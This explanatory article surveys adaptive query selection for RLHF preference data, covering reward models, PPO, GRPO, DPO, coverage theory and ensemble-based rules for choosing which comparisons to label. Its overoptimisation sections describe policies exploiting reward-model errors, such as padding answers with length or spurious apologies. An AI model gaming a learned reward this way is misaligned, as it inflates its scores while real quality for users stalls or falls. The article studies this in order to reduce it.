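# Adaptive Query Selection for Human Preference Data in Reinforcement Learning from Feedback

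## How preference data enter training, and what can be chosen adaptively

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of model outputs. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and training uses many thousands of these judgements to adjust the model. Developers rely on RLHF for qualities that are hard to capture in a single correct answer, such as tone, politeness or creativity. People also generally find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

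Human judgements are expensive, and some improve the model far more than others. Adaptive query selection aims to spend a labelling budget well by using the results of training so far to choose what to ask next. A query is one request for a judgement, usually asking which of two responses to a prompt is better. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

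### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage uses people's comparisons of responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on responses from 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, without the participant's reasons for choosing.

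To learn from such records, most methods assume that every response has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 0.5. The formula allows for noise but assumes that all labellers share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues note that labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that some researchers therefore multiply the score gap by a reliability factor for each person.

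A reward model is a network that learns to predict these scores. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. Its loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives A and B the scores 2 and 1. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the score gap is about 2.7 times as large. An answer to which the reward model already assigned a probability near 1 changes the model very little, which is one reason the choice of questions matters.

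Once trained, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses no person has seen, which makes RLHF affordable. But when the policy writes something unlike the judged examples, the scores are extrapolations. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the responses a policy may produce.

### From scores to policy updates

The next step is to make high-scoring responses more probable. Pushing on the score alone tends to go wrong, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

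average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's current probability and its starting probability. With β at 0.1, the penalty for a response that is now ten times as probable lowers the reward by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that many training runs for reasoning, where a program can check the answer, now omit the penalty.

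Several algorithms can optimise this objective. Here, "optimiser" means one of these algorithms, which turn feedback into policy updates. Machine-learning papers often use the same word for AdamW, a lower-level numerical routine that converts a gradient into a change in each parameter. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) runs AdamW underneath every training method it compares.

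REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, a class of methods that learn from responses the policy has just generated. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The update makes the response more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

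PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) lets a training run take more than one step on the same batch of responses, and runs usually take between one and four. Repeated steps can change the policy too much based on responses that an earlier version of it wrote. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the limit is 20 per cent, PPO stops using that batch to raise the probability of a token in a well-scored response once the token has become 20 per cent more probable. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses these predictions as the baseline.

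GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy, and uses the average score of a group of responses as the baseline. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the policy generates 64 responses to each question. Each response's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses that score 1, 2, 2 and 3 would get signals of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all the responses score the same, every signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

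DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, which leaves

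loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), π is the policy's probability for a response and π₀ the starting model's. Each update raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, with more force where the policy has the order wrong. To express the 73 per cent preference from the earlier example with β at 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. That sounds drastic, but spread over a response of 200 tokens it comes to about 5 per cent a token.

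DPO can train on preference pairs from any source, including new pairs generated every few steps. Because it doesn't require fresh data, people often associate it with old data, and associate PPO and GRPO with fresh data. An experiment that compares PPO on fresh responses with DPO on old ones changes both the algorithm and the age of the data.

### Three choices that often get confused

Whoever collects preference data must decide which model generates the responses, which pairs go to the labeller, and how often to repeat the cycle. People often use terms like "online" and "active" without distinguishing between these decisions.

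Data are on-policy if the current policy, or a very recent version of it, wrote the responses. For anyone training a new model on PRISM, the South African example is off-policy, since Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 wrote the two answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from whether learning is offline, using a fixed dataset collected once before training, or online, gathering new data as training proceeds. A fixed dataset can start out on-policy if the starting model wrote the response pairs, but it gradually becomes off-policy as the model changes.

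*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup, in which the learner picks pairs from an unlabelled pool and sends them for judgement. The pool can stay fixed while the learner adapts its choices after every answer. In practice, a rule gives each candidate pair a selection score, and the learner sends the highest-scoring ones.

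A method can also use fresh responses without selecting among them. In one of the methods that Asghari and colleagues test, the current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt and the labeller sees two of them, chosen at random. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of sampling passive exploration, since it has no mechanism to encourage novelty. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose survey leans towards robotics and control, list on-policy data and uncertainty as separate factors in their overview of query strategies, and some methods use only one of them. Christiano and colleagues ranked queries in 2017 by the disagreement among several reward models, with no special weight on recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues in 2024 favoured recent behaviour and otherwise chose at random.

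The remaining choice is the refresh interval, which is how much training passes before new responses or judgements replace the old ones. Asghari and colleagues compare four methods that show how these choices combine.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Which pair the labeller sees | When the writer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Never |
| Periodic | Policy from the last refresh | Random | Every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons) |
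| Online | Current policy | Random two of sixteen | Every batch of 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Chosen with a model of reward uncertainty | Every batch of 64 comparisons |

Only the step from the third row to the fourth comes close to isolating query selection, but it also adds output layers to the reward model to represent its uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues report that a more complex output layer did not help the other methods. The step from the second row to the third changes the training procedure as well as the interval. The periodic method retrains the reward model and policy from their starting parameters at each refresh, whereas the online method adjusts both slightly after every batch and adds a small positive constant to each training signal to keep the policy from deteriorating.

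### Two loops, and which of them is running

The word "online" can also refer to either of two loops, and the difference matters a good deal for interpreting the experiments. In the generation loop, the policy writes new responses, an existing reward model or judge scores them, and the policy updates. In the labelling loop, new judgements of recent responses update the reward model or the policy. The generation loop takes computing time, while the labelling loop takes people's time unless the judgements are simulated.

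PPO and GRPO generate new responses throughout training. But if a team collects comparisons once, fits a reward model and then runs PPO for weeks, the reward model stays frozen and scores those new responses using only what it learned from the original comparisons.

Many experiments labeled "online" are set up this way. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary how often the model that generates responses is synced with the policy being trained. For instruction-following, they test DPO with syncing after every update, every 5 updates, every 10 updates, and never. In each case, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scored become the chosen and rejected pair. Because no new human labels are collected, an experiment like this can show how much a policy gains from feedback on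 its current responses, but not what new human labels would add.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that updates the reward model, because an old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. The reward model is trained on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10 per cent of older data. A rule labels the samples by checking whether the mathematical answer is correct, so no human labellers are needed. Asghari and colleagues feed the labels back into training after every 64 comparisons, and use a larger model in place of human labellers.

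That last arrangement can look identical to a generation loop, with one frozen model evaluating another model's output. The two differ in what the learner may see and what the experimenters count. Asghari and colleagues let the learner see only which response won, and count every answer as if a person had given it. Athene-RM-8B, by contrast, gives every response a numerical score, and nobody treats these scores as scarce.

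### Win rates and simulated labellers

Most of these experiments report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. *Gemma* (2024), which introduced Google's first Gemma models, reported a win rate of 61.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version against a Mistral model of similar size, in a human evaluation on about 1,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues instead take the judge's predicted probability of preferring the trained model's response to that of the supervised fine-tuned starting model, and average it across 1,000 held-out prompts, so 0.5 means no improvement.

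A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, and changing the judge can change it substantially. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online DPO model scored 83.1 per cent when one version of GPT-4 judged and 60.1 per cent when GPT-4o did. Win rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and the useful number is usually the gap between methods within one experiment.

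Few researchers in this field can afford human judges for the training itself. Kaufmann and colleagues give the delay in getting answers and the variability of human responses as likely reasons why so many studies simulate feedback. Adaptive methods also can't be tested on an archive of old human judgements, because a selection rule may choose any pair, including responses the policy has only just written. Each rule tested therefore needs its own fresh labels, and the offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues alone used 200,000.

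A simulated labeller is a reward model or language model that answers queries in place of a person. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that one is preferred, and samples its answer using that probability. They chose a model much larger than their 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be harder to imitate, as human preferences presumably are.

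The simulated labeller is still easy to learn from. Its noise follows exactly the formula that the learner assumes, and it shows neither the fatigue nor the question-order effects that Kaufmann and colleagues describe in people. Asghari and colleagues also use it to measure the final win rate, so a high rate means that the policy has learned the simulator's preferences.

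## Why fixed preference data stop representing the policy: the theory of coverage

Training changes which responses the policy is likely to write. As this distribution shift grows, a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset has to extrapolate more. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy exploits the reward model's errors, so that the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls.

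### A rare trait

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's responses have some trait, such as an unnecessary apology. If a team collects 10,000 pairs, about 20 of the 20,000 responses will have the trait. The other response in each of those pairs will almost always lack it, so the reward model will be trained on about 20 comparisons that bear directly on the trait.

Now suppose people don't care about the trait. It will still win 13 or more of its 20 comparisons about 13 per cent of the time, by chance. A reward model that exactly fits a record of 13 wins and 7 losses gives the trait a bonus of ln(13/7), or 0.62 points. With β at 0.1, the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.62/0.1), or about 490. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy shows the trait about a third of the time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this error even when it works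 as designed.

If 30 per cent of the current policy's responses now have the trait, another 100 pairs from that policy will contain 200 responses, about 60 of them with the trait. In about 9 pairs both responses will have it, so those pairs can't show whether people like it. But about 42 pairs will compare a response that has the trait with one that doesn't, which is twice as many useful comparisons as the original 10,000 pairs provided. People have to label the new pairs, because the old reward model would repeat its mistake on all 60 responses.

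Real reward models also generalise from other responses, so they can be more or less accurate than the number of direct comparisons suggests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### How overoptimisation grows with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its judgements trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and a policy then optimised against one of these. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score from the trained reward model kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, that second score followed the curve

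R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b lets the policy travel further before quality falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments. The problem also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to GPT-4 win rates for these methods.

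Collecting more comparisons at the start raises the achievable reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Letting the divergence go far beyond log M therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. To double the useful divergence, a team would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. In experiments with up to 300,000 simulated comparisons, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward for the smallest reward model and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The derivation assumes that the choice of pairs uses no information about their rewards, so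 the limit doesn't apply to adaptive query selection.

Even unlimited data from the starting policy may not be enough. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't match human preferences on every possible response. Training finds the best overall fit to the responses in the dataset, but a different fit may be better for the responses the policy generates later.

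Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by giving old comparisons more weight if the current policy is more likely to write both responses. In the trait example, each of the 20 relevant comparisons would get a weight of about 210 (300 times 0.7), so together they would count as about 4,200 comparisons. The weighting corrects the emphasis, but the chance error from having only 20 judgements remains, so they damp the weights heavily to limit such noise.

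Their method raised a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model's win rate, as scored by a simulated judge, from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent without any new labels. The reweighting probably accounts for the smaller part of this gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, and in a separate test with one random seed, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

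### Global and local coverage

Coverage can be expressed as the probability of a response under a later policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. For responses with the trait, this ratio is 300, so an error in scoring them affects the later policy's average reward 300 times as much as it affected the average over the original data.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest such ratio to compare DPO with online reinforcement learning, such as PPO. Both learn from the same fixed comparisons, whose responses come from the starting policy π₀. Two conditions matter:

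- **Global coverage** holds if some constant C satisfies π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y. A policy could put all its probability on any one response, so π₀ must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C.
- **Local coverage**, a form of partial coverage, requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most some limit ε. Its constant, Cε, is never larger than C and may be much smaller.

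Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a policy close to the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. If e is the average squared error of the learned reward on π₀'s responses, the policy's shortfall from the best one is at most proportional to C√e for DPO and Cε√e for online reinforcement learning.

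Their counterexample for DPO needs only three responses. Suppose π₀ generates y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never generates y₃. People like y₁ and y₂ equally, so the best policy stays at 50–50. Suppose DPO instead returns a policy whose implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, each probability falls from 50 to about 45.2 per cent, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to y₃. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂, which is still zero. But the policy now sometimes generates y₃, which has zero probability under π₀, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

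Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates. If the policy starts to generate y₃, the penalty applies to it, whereas DPO restrains the policy only through the responses in the dataset. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the optimised policy can't exceed 2R/β, so local coverage up to that limit is enough. Without the bound on scores, an unlimited score for y₃ would make online reinforcement learning fail too. Developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is reasonable for a separate reward model, but DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

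The contrast is weaker for real language models, which give every response a nonzero probability. If π₀ wrote y₃ one time in a billion, the leak in the example would add a KL penalty of about 0.17 points, on top of any harm from y₃. Local coverage can also be a weak guarantee. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, so a response that the policy writes half the time could still be about e⁴⁰ times as probable as it was under π₀. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio can be exponentially large and assume that it is reasonably small.

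The theorem covers only the generation loop, with the reward model frozen. It therefore shows how fresh responses can keep a policy near the old judgements. It doesn't establish that new judgements help, a question Song and colleagues leave to future work.

### HyPO: fresh responses without fresh labels

The same analysis suggests a fix for DPO called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). HyPO computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of fixed comparisons. It then samples responses to some prompts from the current policy and uses them to estimate that policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. Each update aims to reduce the DPO loss plus a penalty on that divergence. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but generating the responses takes computing time.

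In a Reddit summarisation task judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5 per cent with HyPO, compared with 44.4 per cent with DPO. Its KL divergence was also lower with HyPO, at 49 rather than 69. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4 per cent with HyPO and 42.2 per cent with DPO. Song and colleagues say that HyPO still trails PPO on this task. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

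In the trait example, HyPO would discourage the policy from going from 0.1 to 30 per cent whether or not people liked the trait, because a penalty on distance applies to harmful and useful changes alike.

Pessimism is an alternative that lowers the estimated reward of responses with little evidence behind them. It may require the data to cover only the best policy, rather than every policy near the starting policy. Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty alone would not suffice under this weaker condition. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, has since proved that such a failure can occur when the data contain numerical rewards rather than preferences. The failure arises when β is small and the data contain many rarely seen actions, and a pessimistic method avoids it. In the trait example, pessimism would shrink the 0.62-point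 bonus because only 20 comparisons support it.

### What new labels change

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses the labelling loop using a version of DPO that trains each round on a newly judged batch of pairs from the current policy. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative.

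To reach an error of ε, a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C measures how poorly that policy may cover the target. The on-policy learner needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε), where R limits how far away the target can be. Poor coverage thus multiplies the fixed-data learner's entire 1/ε² requirement, while the on-policy learner needs only about C comparisons per round to overcome it, over a small number of rounds.

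Both learners need a first batch of at least about C comparisons, because a policy can't get feedback on something it almost never writes. If a trait appears in 0.1 per cent of responses, a batch of 100 pairs would miss it about four times in five. The proof also assumes a simple class of policies (linear softmax) and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

### Choosing queries when new interaction is impossible

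In some settings, a learner can ask people questions but can't try new actions. A hospital, for example, may have records of past treatments and doctors willing to compare them, but it can't let an algorithm experiment on patients. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The data consist of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) without rewards.

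One approach, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), asks about pairs of stored trajectories. It picks them at random or where plausible reward models disagree most about the answer. Sim-OPRL, the method that Pace and colleagues propose, asks about simulated trajectories instead. It works as follows:

1. Train several models on the stored data to predict what happens after each action.
2. Train several reward models on the preferences collected so far, and find a good policy for each one, with a penalty for situations in which the predictions are uncertain.
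3. Run these policies in the simulation and ask about the two trajectories whose comparison the reward models disagree on most.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat.

This concentrates questions on behaviour that might be best, whereas OPRL may use them on treatments that no sensible policy would choose.

Both methods need stored data that show what happens under the actions a good policy would take. OPRL queries stored trajectories, which is enough if they also cover the good policy well for learning rewards. Its error bound includes a factor for this reward coverage, which can be very large. Sim-OPRL queries simulated trajectories, and its bound lacks that factor, but its queries are useful only if the simulation is accurate where a good policy would go. If the simulation's errors alone reduce performance by ε₀, the number of queries needed to reach a total shortfall of ε is proportional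 to 1/(ε − ε₀)². For a target shortfall of 20 points, a simulation whose errors account for 15 points requires 16 times as many queries as a perfect simulation.

In a simulated sepsis task, Sim-OPRL came within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale after about 225 queries. OPRL needed about 642, even when it chose pairs by disagreement. A method that could interact with the real environment needed 75. Sim-OPRL's advantage over OPRL was smaller in a grid-navigation task, where it needed 49 queries and OPRL needed 66. When the stored data came from a perfect policy, the trajectories were nearly identical and gave people little to compare.

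A chatbot writing a single reply doesn't have this simulation problem, because the result of adding a token to a text is known. What happens next becomes uncertain again when the policy must predict a user's reply or the effect of an action in the outside world.

### From coverage to a refresh interval

Developers can use coverage theory to compare kinds of data, but not to decide whether to collect new labels hourly or monthly. The theory's constants depend on the most extreme ratio over all possible responses, which nobody can measure for a large language model.

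Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that if a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69bd, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.1bd. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances add up to d, and it must fail beyond some unknown number of stages.

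Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of relabelling and retraining with a simulated labeller. Most methods gained less after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This fits the predicted slowdown, but results from one small, 410-million-parameter policy can't establish a general schedule. The estimate also measures stages by how far the policy moves, and two training runs can take very different numbers of updates to move the same distance. Choosing how often to relabel therefore requires measuring how quickly a particular policy moves and how quickly its reward model loses accuracy, as well as knowing the price of new labels.

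## Rules for choosing which comparison to ask about

When labels are scarce, a selection rule has to estimate how useful each answer would be before anyone gives it. Most rules need some measure of what the reward model hasn't yet learned, and a single reward model can't supply one. If it gives each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, people may be evenly split, or the model may have no evidence about which they prefer.

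An ensemble can help tell these cases apart. It is a set of reward models, or of small output networks (heads) on one model, that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random parameters. The members tend to agree where the comparisons provide enough information to predict the preference, and to disagree elsewhere.

### Disagreement among four ensemble members

Suppose a team can ask about one of three pairs, and each of four ensemble members predicts the probability that the first response wins:

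| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average prediction | Average of the four entropies | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the first response wins with probability p, the entropy is

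H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

A rule that ranks pairs by the entropy of the average prediction ties A with B. But an answer to A can't show which member is right, because all four made the same prediction. An answer to B can. If the members start with equal weight and the first response wins, Bayes' rule changes their weights from 0.25 each to 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40. Information gain measures how much an answer should narrow down the members in this way:

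information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this formula to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data would remove, and the information gain estimates it from the members' disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that would remain because people disagree or the responses are equally good, and the average of the members' own entropies estimates it. For pair B, 0.28 of the 0.69 nats is epistemic and 0.41 is aleatoric. For pair A, all 0.69 is aleatoric.

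These estimates depend on how well the ensemble has been trained. Four members may all predict 0.5 because people are divided, or because the members haven't learned anything yet. AERO, the training method that Singhal and colleagues propose, discards pairs whose average entropy is above 0.6, which for a single prediction means a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The filter would drop pair A and keep B and C. AERO leaves the filter off for the first eight rounds, while the ensemble learns from 1,024 labelled comparisons, to avoid discarding pairs that look ambiguous only because the ensemble is undertrained.

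Variance is simpler to compute than information gain, and it also picks pair B. The two usually give similar rankings, but they can differ when an outcome is nearly certain. Two members that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have a slightly higher variance (0.0025) than two that predict 0.90 and 0.99 (0.0020). But the information gain is more than four times as high for the second two (0.022 against 0.005), because an unexpected loss would be strong evidence against the member that predicted 0.99.

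Volume removal is an older rule that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017 to teach robots. It chooses the question whose answer would rule out the most possible reward functions, assuming the person gives the less helpful answer. When people answer noisily, an answer only reduces each reward function's weight, in proportion to how unlikely that function made the answer. Either answer to pair A removes half of the total weight, and so does either answer to pair B, so the rule ties them. But an answer to A halves the weight of every reward function, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that uninformative questions can get the highest volume-removal scores. Information gain avoids this problem with the same amount of computation, and it also tends to choose questions that people find easier to answer.

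### Many heads on one backbone

Training 100 copies of a large reward model would take far too much compute. An epistemic neural network approximates such an ensemble by taking an extra input, an index Z, and giving a different prediction for each value of Z. Preference researchers use designs in which Z selects one of many small heads attached to the same large model, or backbone. The backbone processes each response once, and each head then turns the result into a score with little extra computation.

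Asghari and colleagues attach three kinds of network to their 9-billion-parameter backbone:

- **A point-estimate head** gives the ordinary reward score when Z is 0. It learns together with the backbone.
- **100 prior networks**, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, keep their random starting parameters permanently.
- **100 differential networks**, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, learn from the comparisons without changing the backbone.

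For each Z from 1 to 100, the model adds in the outputs of prior network Z and differential network Z. Together, these networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

The prior networks stop the ensemble from settling on a single answer too early. Each differential network can learn to offset its prior's random output where comparisons exist, but elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the members disagree. AERO, which uses 20 heads, instead penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with a penalty that fades as data accumulate.

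In Asghari and colleagues' method, the policy's 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, the 100 ensemble members predict the probability that the first response wins, and the labeller sees the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables and fruit as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

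Asghari and colleagues produced this example before the heads were trained on any comparisons, so the variance came from random networks. It was probably highest where the backbone represented the two responses most differently. Even without training, then, choosing high-variance pairs steers the labeller away from paraphrases. Training should also lower the variance for kinds of differences where the comparisons have already made people's preferences clear.

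If the ensemble's heads share a backbone that represents two responses in the same way, no head can distinguish them, and the ensemble will show no disagreement even if people would care about the difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty deeper in the network might help.

### Looking for likely winners or large gaps

Rules based purely on disagreement ignore how good the responses are. Melikidze and colleagues compare one such rule, InfoMax, with two that look for the best responses and two that look for large differences in quality. All five start from the average score that the heads give each response and the standard deviation of those scores:

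upper score = average + c × standard deviation

lower score = average − c × standard deviation

The constant c sets how wide a range of scores counts as plausible. With σ again turning a score gap into a probability, the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that response i beats response j are

U(i, j) = σ(upper score of i − lower score of j)

L(i, j) = σ(lower score of i − upper score of j)

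Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses. W's plausible scores run from 2.5 to 3.5, X's from 2 to 3, Y's from −1 to 2, and Z's from −2.5 to −1.5. The rules then choose three different pairs:

| Rule | How it chooses the two responses | Usual choice here |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range, U − L | X and Y |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draw a random plausible score for every response and take the highest; redraw until a different response comes first | W and X |
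| MaxMinLCB | Take the response whose worst L against any rival is highest, then the rival that gives it that worst value | W and X |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Take the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | W and Z |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest U | W and Z |

InfoMax chooses to compare X and Y because Y's score is very uncertain and might come close to X's. The predicted probability that X beats Y ranges from 0.5 to 0.98, while the probability that W beats Z ranges only from 0.98 to nearly 1.

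DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to avoid picking poor options along the way. Avoiding poor options makes sense when the comparison is shown to a customer who needs a good answer. A paid labeller loses nothing by reading a bad response, so a rule for collecting training data has less reason to avoid one. DTS and DRTS draw their scores at random, so responses with uncertain scores are sometimes picked too. In the example, X scores higher than W in about one draw in eight.

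InfoMax treats the two responses' scores as if they varied independently, so it can overstate the uncertainty about a comparison. Suppose one head gives two responses the scores 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both heads predict that the first response wins 73 per cent of the time, so they agree about the comparison. But each response's score has a standard deviation of 1, and with c at 1, InfoMax's range for the win probability runs from 0.27 to 0.95. Comparisons reveal only score differences, so the basic loss does not prevent the heads' scores from drifting apart like this. Melikidze and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that keeps each head's scores centred near zero.

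### Informing the reward model or giving the policy a clear signal

A rule that picks the pair with the largest expected gap would choose C from the three pairs in the first example. The ensemble would learn nothing from the answer, since all four members already give the first response a 95 per cent chance of winning. The argument for choosing C is that the policy may still learn from it, because the policy may still be writing responses like the worse one even though the reward model already scores the better one higher.

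Melikidze and colleagues base DRTS and DeltaUCB on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more for training than the quality of either one. A pair with a large gap also has a more reliable label. If the ensemble's predictions are correct, the better response in C loses only once in 20 comparisons, while the winner of A is decided by chance. In B, if one of the four members' predictions is correct, the more likely winner loses between 10 and 20 per cent of the time, but the predictions don't yet show which response that is.

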